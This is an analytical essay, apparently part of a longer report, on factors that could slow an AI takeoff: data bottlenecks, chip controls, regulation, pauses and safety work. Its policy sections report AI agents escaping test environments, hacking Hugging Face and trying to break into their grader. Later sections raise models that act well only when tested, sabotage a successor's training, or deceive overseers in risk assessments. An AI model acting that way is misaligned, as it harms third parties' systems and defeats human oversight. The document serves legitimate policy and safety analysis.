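AI-written text is plentiful. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. How useful this text is for training depends mainly on whether people or software can remove the mistakes.

Suppose a model answers one in ten hard mathematics problems correctly. If it attempts a million problems and a program checks the answers, the developer gets 100,000 correct solutions. Training on them makes the model more reliable because they are much better than its average work. Without a checker, nine-tenths of the new training material would be wrong, and the model would mostly learn to repeat its own errors.

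Villalobos and colleagues reviewed experiments in which models trained repeatedly on other models' output. Their writing became more uniform and less realistic with each round, because the models lost information about the variety of human writing. Mixing in human data reduced the damage. Those experiments date from 2024 or earlier, but in September 2026 Forethought still found that purely model-written data often does worse than a mixture that includes human data.

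*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) offers a way to measure the value of a reused or derived token relative to a token of fresh text. If that value were a quarter, 40 trillion derived tokens would be worth 10 trillion fresh ones. Developers with spare computing power could still gain from such low-value tokens, but producing them would take chips away from experiments.

A model can also learn from a better model's answers. Transformer reports that the major companies routinely use their largest models to train smaller, cheaper ones. This helps developers who are behind catch up, but the leading model has no better model to learn from.

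### A proof and a clinical trial

Automatic grading works well for mathematics and code. The strongest remaining argument for a data bottleneck is that progress will be much slower where feedback is rare, slow or a matter of opinion. Compare a mathematical proof with a trial of a new drug, using invented numbers:

| | Proof | Clinical trial |
|---|---|---|
| Time to get a verdict | 10 minutes on one computer | 3 years with 2,000 patients |
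| Verdicts in three years from one computer or one trial | About 158,000 | 1 |
| What 10,000 tests at once would need | 10,000 computers | 20 million patients |
| Time for five attempts, each using the result of the last | 50 minutes, plus time to think | 15 years, plus time to think |

More AI labour could still help with the drug. If only one candidate in ten works, an AI that could pick it out would avoid nine failed trials, but the successful trial would still take three years. Researchers might instead use a blood test that gives a result in three months, but a drug can improve the test result without making patients live longer, much as a model can satisfy a grader without doing the task. Transformer suggests that an AI might have to wait far longer, 60 years, to learn which medicines slow ageing.

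AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, mastered chess in four hours of training by playing against itself. But self-driving cars have taken decades, partly because developers can't let a car crash millions of times on real roads. Companies also have to record physical skills before they can train robots on them. Clark describes a sensor glove that Meta designed to record how people handle objects.

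In *The Goodhart Singularity*, the policy researcher Tom Reed (2026) extends the argument to most of the economy. He argues that writing about a job is a poor substitute for doing it, and that training AI on it is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. More efficient learning wouldn't help where no record of the work exists. Simulation wouldn't help much either, because success often depends on what customers want, which nobody knows until they choose. In his view, AI would therefore have to spread through the economy before it could become superintelligent in most fields, which would make the takeoff slow and visible.

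Forethought replies that learning methods carry over between fields much better than trained models do. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero mastered both games using the same learning method. If AI researchers found a method as efficient as human learning, AI would need only about as much practice at each job as a person does. A thousand people recording their work for four months would provide over 300 years of experience. Forethought guesses that in competitive industries, AI could learn to do most of the work within a year of an intelligence explosion.

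Companies might refuse to share such records with an AI developer that could help their rivals. But micro1, which supplies training data, has committed to spending $1 billion on company data in 12 months, according to *micro1 commits $1bn to company data for AI agents, financed by Citi* (Constantin, 2026). It therefore seems to expect many companies to sell at some price.

Forethought's answer is persuasive for office work, where people already do the job well and a computer can record most of it. It is much weaker for drug discovery, because recordings can't show whether an untested drug works, however many there are. Reed also doubts that researchers could recognise a better way of learning without a wide range of real problems to test it on. Forethought suggests testing whether a method developed on code and mathematics also works on unfamiliar games and accounting software. Success would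 be good evidence about digital work but weaker evidence about hospitals and factories.

### Where AI research belongs

The speed of feedback in AI research varies. Code tests finish within minutes and small training runs within hours or days, but the largest runs take months, and it may take years to learn whether a line of research was worth pursuing. Patel's argument from mathematics therefore applies best to engineering and small experiments.

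AI companies have a great advantage over drug companies because they own the place where the work happens. They can record their researchers, see where an AI fails and build practice tasks to correct it, without finding patients or customers. Reed still expects data to delay them. He told Transformer that research depends on unwritten knowledge, including how to run huge computing clusters and make chips. He thinks that even if every TSMC employee wore a camera, collecting the recordings would take months and the first attempt to use them would fail. He expects such delays to add several years to a takeoff.

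Forethought sees two other causes of delay. First, developers now improve their data largely by drawing on human experts and human-made software. Once AI is better than the experts, it will have to create better examples from scratch, which takes more thought and computing power. Second, AI will invent techniques that no human has written about. Today's models understand the transformer partly because they were trained on many tutorials and programs that use it, and no such material would exist for a new technique.

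Forethought would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the length of an intelligence explosion, because it expects them to slow every step by about the same proportion. For example, if each of four successive improvements that would have taken 8, 4, 2 and 1 months took 50% longer, the total would rise from 15 months to 22.5, but progress would still accelerate.

The assumption that the delay factor stays the same at every step is weak, since good data could get harder to produce as AI advances. If the factor instead grew by half at each step, the four improvements would take 12, 9, 6.75 and about 5 months, or almost three years in all. Progress would stop accelerating only if the factor at least doubled at each step, and nobody has measured how fast it would grow.

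## Government restriction

Scarce chips or data slow a takeoff only until developers find a way round the scarcity. Governments can create scarcity on purpose and punish anyone who gets round it. They can intervene at five points:

| What the state limits | What it delays | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of advanced chips | Bigger training runs, more experiments and more copies of finished models | Work on better algorithms with existing chips |
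| Data centres and power | The installation of new chips | Use of existing sites, and building elsewhere |
| Large training runs, through licences or a halt | The next leading model | Small experiments, use of existing models and chip purchases |
| The use of AI in AI research | The feedback loop in which AI improves AI | Research by people, and all other uses of AI |
| Release to customers | AI's economic impact | Use inside the company that built the model |

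Government restrictions take effect at different speeds. Halting training or the use of AI in research could slow a company the same day. Refusing permission for a large data centre may make little difference for a year or two, because the site would have taken that long to open anyway.

*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) distinguishes three ways to slow AI development: input limits, which reduce the resources available for it; safety gates, which a model must pass before work continues; and speed limits, which cap progress over a given period. Leicht thinks a lasting slowdown would need all three in sequence. He also expects that if nobody prepares a careful method, politicians will use a blunt one, such as shutting down one or two laboratories.

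### Release and internal use

A ban on release slows AI's economic impact much more than its capability. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Anthropic declined to release its Mythos model to the public in spring 2026, saying it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities. The company's own researchers still used it, including for work on its successors. In one test, Anthropic asked its models to speed up code that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

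Anthropic made that decision itself, but a government ban on release would leave the same gap. A ban might even speed up research for a while, because chips that would have served customers could run experiments instead. Research would slow down later, because a company that can't sell its best model has less money to spend on the next data centre.

### US chip controls

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the latest step, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) brought into force on 19 November 2026. Chinese companies had been renting restricted chips in other countries, and BIS (2026) says the rule aims to stop remote computing from undermining the limits on physical shipments. Suppliers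 now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. Data centres that already do this have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass chips on.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of calculations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 that does 1,000 trillion 16-bit calculations a second scores 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. That is less than a fifth of the 4,000-chip cluster used earlier to illustrate Carmack's argument.

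Chip export controls on China can't directly slow the leading developers, because every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI. Chips are in short supply, so the controls may even help American companies slightly by removing rival buyers.

The effect of export controls on Chinese AI is hard to measure. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023 (range 4 to 14 months), but the first controls came before that period, so there is no earlier gap to compare. Brookings attributes Chinese laboratories' shortage of computing power to limited capital as well as export controls. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies were on course to invest $600–700 billion in capital projects in 2026 alone.

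The evidence about hardware is a little clearer. The Hudson Institute, which favours the controls, estimates that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the ratio could reach 17 by 2027. Epoch AI finds that controls on chipmaking equipment make it more expensive for China to produce chips in the quantities that leading models need. But Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* reports that China's self-sufficiency in AI chips rose from below 10% in 2020 to 41% in 2025. By April 2026, Nvidia had not sold China any H200s, one of its more powerful chips, because Beijing was blocking the purchases, so part of China's shortage is its own government's choice. Eye on China also doubts that the controls have created much of a gap between the two countries' best models.

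Many restricted chips still reach China. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) relays an estimate from the chip analysts SemiAnalysis that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have arrived there. At New Carlisle's rate of about 1.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, that would be over 900,000 H100-equivalents, more than New Carlisle has. The American Action Forum, a think tank, says officials can't track chips at scale and buyers can hide behind subsidiaries. BIS wrote a rule to cover the affiliates of listed companies, but its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the rule on hold until 10 January 2027.

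The November rule may prove more effective. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers have delayed or cancelled since the rule came in. It expects that Chinese laboratories may respond by training models at home and running them overseas. So far, the controls have plausibly slowed AI progress in China, although the effect is unmeasured, and they have not visibly slowed progress at the frontier.

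### Europe, consumer law and local votes

The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026) that the European Commission gained the power on 2 August to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their sale. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is more. For a company with a turnover of $60 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.8 billion, which would buy about 40 megawatts of servers at Epoch AI's typical price, though losing European customers could cost the company far more.

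Bloomberg reported on 4 December, according to Reuters, that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps within the month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents broke out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web noted in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026) that some lawyers think a research exemption puts such tests beyond the Commission's reach. If they are right, the EU can restrict the release of models much more than their internal development. Nobody has shown that the EU's powers have slowed capabilities progress. METR reported in November that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, although those powers were then only about three months old.

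The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is using consumer protection law to investigate AI companies. It demanded documents about safety incidents and safeguards from Anthropic and OpenAI (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, CBS News, October 2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, Axios, October 2026). The inquiry has taken up some executives' time, but it has not stopped a training run, and METR's November report shows no slowdown attributable to it.

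Voters have been more hostile to the construction of AI data centres. On 3 November 2026 they opposed data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* found that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. These votes can't yet have slowed capabilities, because many of the affected sites would not have been running for a year or more. Companies may also build in towns that are more willing to host them. The votes would affect takeoff speed if they spread so widely that developers had chips but no sites where they could run them.

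### Proposals to slow the leading developers

In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, a research arm of Anthropic, argued in *When AI builds itself* that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the development of the most advanced AI. Anthropic said it expected to slow or pause its own work if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The proposal is demanding because several well-funded laboratories in different countries would have to stop on the same terms, each with proof that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts and ends a pause and who settles disputes.

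The Council on Foreign Relations describes this as a call for multilateral arms control. Anthropic itself compares it to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the 1987 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union eliminated a class of missiles and inspected each other's sites. Anthropic concedes that AI is harder to police because a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo, the same chips have many innocent uses, and a developer that secretly continued could take the lead. Inspection systems for earlier technologies also took decades to build, and Anthropic thinks the world no longer has that much time.

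A single company could pause at any time, but this would mainly change which company leads. An agreement between companies would achieve more, though Felstead (2026) warned in Lawfare that antitrust law might prevent it. A law that imposed the same limits on every company would avoid the antitrust problem because the companies would not need to make an agreement with one another.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has moved towards supporting such a law. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared advanced AI to aircraft and proposed that outside experts test every model above a threshold of computing power for four kinds of danger: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could bring about the other three sooner. The government could then block the model's deployment. This would mainly limit release, so a developer might still learn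 a great deal from a model it was not allowed to sell.

His November essay, which followed a September call for a slowdown, goes further into the laboratory. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation with five principles. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains what each would require of companies at or near the frontier:

1. **Risk assessment:** the developer assesses the risks every time it starts to train a leading model or use one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
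2. **Testing and auditing:** government agencies or licensed outsiders test models, with the power to block both release and internal training.
3. **Embedded evaluators:** outsiders work inside the company with access like an employee's, as bank supervisors do.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement:** the developer waits before it uses a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
5. **Pacing the frontier:** the law blocks the training or deployment of models above set levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match.

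The first and third principles mostly provide information, while each of the other three could hold back a model before its public release. Amodei still considers a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable". He also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that states have led AI regulation so far and the federal government is still debating whether to override them.

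Anthropic has started to apply the fourth principle to itself. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research on making later models more capable, though safety and security work can go ahead. Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

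The length of the wait matters most if self-improvement becomes very fast. If each generation of model must wait before helping to build the next, a 14-day wait allows 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 90-day wait four. At today's pace, even a 90-day wait would delay progress by much less than 90 days, because researchers could keep working with the previous model. If the new model would have made research 1.5 times as fast, they would do in those 90 days what would have taken 60 with the new model, a loss of 30 days. A developer might also avoid the rule by improving its model in steps too small to count as significant, so the law would have to consider their combined effect.

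Anthropic has also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. In *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Constantin (2026) notes that a day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

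### Rivals, slow laws and portable algorithms

The usual objection to a national slowdown is that rivals abroad will continue. If American developers stopped completely and Chinese ones kept their present pace, the average gap of seven months would close in seven months. If American developers worked at half speed instead, their lead would last 14 months. An American law could therefore slow development for a year or so before the country lost its lead, but stretching a takeoff over many years would require either foreign cooperation or a way to slow other countries too.

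Catching up might take longer than this arithmetic suggests, because developers who are behind learn partly from better models, which would stop appearing during a pause. Amodei also wants tighter export controls to protect the lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the United States can safely take reasonable precautions and lists the three export-control bills that Amodei supports: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

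Restricting hardware is the best way for governments to slow AI development in other countries. So few companies make advanced chips, memory and chipmaking machines that a few governments acting together could restrict nearly everyone's access to them. This leverage shrinks as China builds its own supply chain, and it is much weaker over chips that buyers already have.

Some critics think that even American companies would never agree to slow down. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of it, citing Elon Musk first and then China. He also doubted that Anthropic meant its June proposal. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that the proposal came days after the company had reportedly filed to go public. Suspicion of Anthropic's motives could make an agreement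 harder to reach, but it does not affect whether a verified pause would work. Musk's reluctance is a reason to prefer a legally required pause to a voluntary one.

Laws may arrive too late, however. Amodei fears that AI could go from a toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the several years that Congress can take to act. Leicht adds that passing a bill may take longer than a generation of models, and that quarterly reports could miss a great deal in 2027. Governments also reverse restrictions. The Biden administration issued worldwide chip rules in January 2025, the Trump administration announced four months later that it would not enforce them, and BIS formally removed most of them only in November 2026. Officials who already have legal authority can act quickly, though. BIS filed its rule on remote access on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. A law that gave an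 agency standing powers and adjustable thresholds would let the government respond faster than a law that needed a new vote for each new danger.

Algorithms are harder to restrict than chips because people can email them across borders. The rules that BIS removed in November included a control on AI model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Better algorithms also weaken limits on computing power. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, a cap that blocks a dangerous model today would have to be a hundred times lower in two years to block a model with the same ability.

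Leicht thinks limits on inputs are easy to game. For example, a company told to spend less on research and more on running models could run a hundred thousand AI researchers and count that as running models. But people and AIs need chips to test new algorithms, so a cap on all the computing power a developer uses would slow the search for new algorithms. The size of the slowdown depends on how well extra thinking can replace experiments.

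Some of these limits are easier to verify than others. Satellites can find a gigawatt site and chip makers can count what they sell, so a ban on new data centres would be fairly easy to check. A ban on training would be harder, because someone would have to know what the chips are being used for. Evaluators inside companies could help, and American developers have begun to admit them, but China would have to accept similar access to its own laboratories.

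Rival governments might accept inspections because none of them wants an AI that nobody can control. This shared fear is the main reason to hope for an agreement, since a country that secretly continued development would also run that risk. There is little evidence that governments fear it enough to accept inspections. Amodei welcomes White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline is a much smaller concession than letting inspectors into each other's data centres.

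### When a pause ends

A pause can delay superintelligence and still make the eventual takeoff faster. If companies keep buying chips while the law stops them from training larger models, they build up a hardware overhang. The following table assumes that chip stocks otherwise grow 2.5-fold a year, their recent rate, and that developers used all the chips they could before the restriction began:

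| Restriction lasting two years | Growth in chips | Growth in the largest training run | Further jump possible when it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs stop growing, chip stocks don't | 6.25 times | None | 6.25 times |
| Training runs grow 1.5-fold a year | 6.25 times | 2.25 times | 2.8 times |
| Training runs and chip stocks both stop growing | None | None | None |

Better algorithms would enlarge the jump. If small experiments continued and made training three times as efficient each year, a 56-fold leap in effective compute would be possible when the first restriction ended. Without the restriction, developers would have made that gain in steps over two years. After the restriction, they could try to make it in a single run lasting a few months, without building any of the intermediate systems that Christiano expects to change the world first.

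The leap could be smaller in practice. Investors might buy fewer chips if they didn't know when training would resume, and methods that worked in small experiments might fail in a run larger than any before. A government could also raise the permitted size of training runs gradually. Leicht calls it a "blunder" to stop AI progress and resume it later in a worse position, and prefers to control its pace throughout. Limiting chip production as well would avoid most of the overhang, although idle factories could restart sooner than new ones could open.

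A pause that covers only some countries carries a further risk. When it ends, companies in those countries would have spare chips and a smaller lead, or none, so they would have a strong reason to use all those chips at once.

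## The time needed for safety work

The time needed to make AI safe will slow a takeoff only if developers wait for the safety work before they build the next system. People who expect this slowdown often confuse the claim that a slow takeoff would give researchers time to make AI safe, which is hard to dispute, with the claim that the takeoff will be slow because making AI safe takes a long time.

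Suppose a company needs four months to build each new generation of AI and ten months to learn how to control it. If the company finishes this safety work before it starts building the next generation, each generation takes 14 months and five take almost six years. If it doesn't wait, the safety work is just as hard, but the company builds five generations in 20 months and by then has finished the safety work on only the first.

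### Reasons to wait

Fear of catastrophe is the best reason for a developer to wait, because it applies both to models the company sells and to models it uses only internally. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. But evidence of danger is usually ambiguous, and a company that has spent billions on a model has an incentive to interpret the evidence favourably.

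Customers can refuse to buy an unreliable AI, but only once it is for sale. Their demands can therefore delay a release without delaying research. Customers and safety researchers may also care about different things. For example, a bank wants an AI to get its accounts right, but an AI that does so perfectly could still sabotage the training of its successor.

The threat of lawsuits deters ordinary harm best, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. A company worth $50 billion has no more to fear in court from a $10 trillion disaster than from a $100 billion one. Developers could be sued over research as well as sales, though, since a model can damage outsiders' computers during testing. A law that made every developer wait would be more direct, but it would face the same obstacles as any other government restriction.

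### Amodei's September essay

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. One of his two reasons was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI.

The other was an incident in July, when a group of OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei writes that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that graded them. OpenAI said its AI had gone to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal", according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026). The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over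 the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

He proposes three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators:** each leading company admits outside evaluators, who check whether it keeps its safety promises.
2. **Democratic coordination:** companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
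3. **Global coordination:** democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that everyone complies.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. That step doesn't slow anything by itself, but it would let outsiders confirm that a company was slowing down.

Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster, if researchers spent it on alignment, the work of getting AI to pursue what people intend. This is a judgement about how much more time would help, not an estimate of how long alignment takes. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. But he calls today's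 models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

Rivals endorsed the essay the same day. Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and Musk's entire response was "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*). ABC News reported that Altman also committed OpenAI to embedded evaluators. That commitment makes OpenAI easier to monitor, but it doesn't require the company to wait.

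Anthropic has imposed the clearest delays since September on itself: it postponed its next pretraining run by six weeks, paused general releases, and set a 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help improve later ones. Amodei said the 14 days could grow over time, according to The Straits Times. The wait is not yet part of the company's formal safety policy. On 2 December Anthropic (2026) still listed the version that took effect in July.

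The mathematician Olle Häggström finds the 14-day wait absurdly short. He had compared Amodei's September proposal to a driver near the Grand Canyon, in thick fog, who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 when he ought to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) changes the 50 to 85. He supposes that, once self-improvement takes off, AI needs six more generations to reach a critical level of ability. Six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days, the length Amodei recommends for a future law, would add up to about a year to a year and a half, close to the lower end of Amodei's "year or two". These totals are upper limits on the delay, because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait. Amodei himself describes the 14-day wait as an experiment and a small first step.

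### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

A written policy could make a company wait when its executives would rather not. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, and it includes a threshold for AI that automates research. Anthropic counts the threshold as met in either of two cases:

- Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
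- AI progress accelerates dramatically, for reasons that probably include the automation of AI research.

Dramatic acceleration means that Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the normal rate. The doubled rate must exceed both the rate the company would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it sustained, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the doubling, so that progress would probably accelerate even more if the trend continued.

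The policy defines a doubled rate as two years' progress in one. If training compute and the efficiency of algorithms each normally grow threefold a year, effective compute grows ninefold a year. At the doubled rate, it would grow 81-fold a year, because the second ninefold gain multiplies the first. Making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

Anthropic's public report in August put the company below this level, but the private version said the company was plausibly above it, according to Brinsa. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. After reading METR's separate finding that the pace had doubled, Cotra concluded that Anthropic did seem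 to have crossed it.

Five days after METR's review, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which bases the decision on future models and the overall rate of progress rather than on current models. A day earlier, in a published safety assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had concluded with some uncertainty that this model had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration.

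Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. Under the policy, the company plans to take several precautions:

- run ambitious research projects to protect its models from the best-funded thieves
- keep records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models
- test its models' behaviour systematically, partly by examining their internal workings
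- get better at finding weaknesses in its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them
- publish reports on the risks, with at least one independent review

These precautions require staff and computing power, but development can continue in the meantime. Anthropic promises to delay development only if it has, or will soon have, a model past the threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It must then continue the delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risks, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

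Anthropic's promise to wait therefore lasts no longer than its lead. If Anthropic were five months ahead and the safety work needed two years, it would have to wait less than five months. A company in a close race would not have to wait at all. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but that is a weaker commitment.

### Competition and coordination

Before February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to reducing the risks from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The current version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company's reason is that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic weakened its promise to wait because this could happen,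 though it says it has not happened yet.

Joe Benton, who left a safety team at Anthropic in September, describes the same problem from the employees' side. ABC News quotes him as saying that many safety researchers feel their companies are "trapped in a race to build superintelligence". If they stop, less conscientious people take their place, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm.

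In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but doubts that the industry should police itself, because Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Karpf looks instead to regulation to change what companies gain by racing.

Competition doesn't always defeat waiting, however. Suppose two companies each value getting ahead, or not falling behind, at 20 points, and each would lose 100 points in a disaster:

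| | Added chance of disaster if this company races | Expected loss from racing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival is waiting | 30% | 30 points | Wait |
| The rival is already racing | 10%, on top of the rival's 30% | 10 points | Race |

With these invented numbers, each company prefers to wait if the other waits and to race if the other races. Both outcomes are stable, so the result depends on what each expects the other to do. Embedded evaluators could help by letting each company confirm that its rival had stopped. But if the companies thought racing alone added only a 10% chance of disaster, each would race whatever the other did. Better information would then not change their choices, and only a penalty for racing would make them wait.

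Competing American companies also need permission to make such an agreement, so Amodei suggests that the government issue waivers from antitrust law. China is harder to include. Even if American companies all preferred to wait for one another, they might still race because they can't see what Chinese laboratories are doing.

Amodei argues in his November essay that competition can also reward caution, which he calls a "race to the top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this. This could spread practices that hurt a company less than losing good researchers would. It is less likely to spread a delay of a year or two, because a company that waits that long could lose its position. Amodei also concedes that the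 method works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

Parekh cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after it announced the 14-day wait and the postponed training run. This is weak evidence that investors didn't mind the delays, since it covers only one morning's trading and they may have thought the delays too short to matter.

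### AI that does safety research

Safety work would delay a takeoff less if AI could do most of it. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a 2023 essay that tries to reconstruct OpenAI's strategy, lays out the argument that researchers can use each generation of AI to align the next, as long as no generation is too big a leap from the one before. The argument assumes that building an AI that helps with alignment is much easier than solving alignment, and that checking alignment research is much easier than doing it.

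The essay also gives reasons to think this would be fairly safe. Alignment research may require only narrow AI, and older models would be aligning newer ones, so building the assistants would do little to advance AI's abilities. If today's models don't threaten humanity, they should be able to help build slightly better assistants that don't either.

AI is likely to help most with failures that people have already identified and can measure, because it can try many methods and keep the one that scores best. People may not yet have a way to measure the failures that matter most in a takeoff, and a more capable model might learn to behave well only when it detects a test.

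AI might also assess its own safety. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI past the acceleration threshold might do much of the analysis behind risk assessments and be able to deceive people or manipulate the evidence. The company therefore recommends very high standards of proof, which would take time to meet. Even an honest AI might be a poor judge of which ideas deserve attention, because a proposal can't be scored until somebody has tried it.

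Poor judgement does more damage when AI produces a lot of ideas. Suppose researchers have 32 proposals, only one of which is good, and pick a winner through five knockout rounds. A judge who is right 80% of the time in each round would pick the good proposal about 33% of the time. A judge who is right 60% of the time would pick it about 8% of the time, not far above the 3% expected from picking at random.

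If AI's judgement were that poor, choosing between ideas could take longer than producing them. People could judge the ideas instead, but that would limit safety work to human speed. A commenter on *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* says that people can evaluate alignment while they are at least partly smarter than the AI, but sees no workable way to do so afterwards.

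Successful automation would make a careful takeoff faster. In the example of the company that needs ten months of safety work for each generation, suppose AI did four-fifths of that work in almost no time and people did the rest. The safety work would then take two months, and five generations would take two and a half years instead of almost six. If AI also cut the building time from four months to two weeks, five generations would take about a year, and safety work would account for four-fifths of that time. Skipping the safety work would then make the company five times as fast, so the temptation to race would be greater than before.

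### Starting early to go slowly

Some people think the best way to get enough time for safety work is to begin the takeoff soon. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that an early takeoff is more likely to be slow, though it doesn't dispute that a late, slow takeoff would be safer still. An early takeoff is more likely to be slow partly because fewer spare chips exist for a sudden expansion. Coordination should also be easier now than later, when there might be more companies in more countries. Only a handful of companies lead the field, most of them take the risks seriously, and they need so much computing power that outsiders can see who they are.

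The essay adds that a month during the takeoff is more useful than a month before it, because researchers can experiment on powerful systems instead of guessing about them, governments have something definite to regulate, and the public can adapt. Amodei makes the same point with a comparison to bacteria. If this is right, developers might do better to use up spare chips now than to hold back and risk a sudden jump in capabilities later.

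Commenters on the essay disagreed about how good this trade is. One guessed that a six-month pause before the takeoff would shorten the takeoff by three months, because better hardware would let AI improve faster afterwards. By that estimate, the pause is a mistake if a month during the takeoff is worth more than twice as much as a month before it. Another commenter guessed that a month during the takeoff is worth ten times as much for alignment research.

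A more basic objection, raised by one commenter, is that companies can't choose a slow takeoff because its speed depends mostly on the technology. On this view, companies can mainly choose to make takeoff start earlier, and if it then turns out to be fast anyway, they have given up years of preparation for nothing. Another commenter thought that governments would find the argument weak and suspect motivated reasoning, since it supports what AI companies already want to do. The essay's two writers don't fully accept the argument either.

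Events since 2023 support part of this argument. Chips were scarce in 2026, and a few companies still led the field. But METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had doubled suggests that an early start doesn't guarantee a slow transition. Chinese laboratories were only months behind, so coordination among Western companies was no longer enough.

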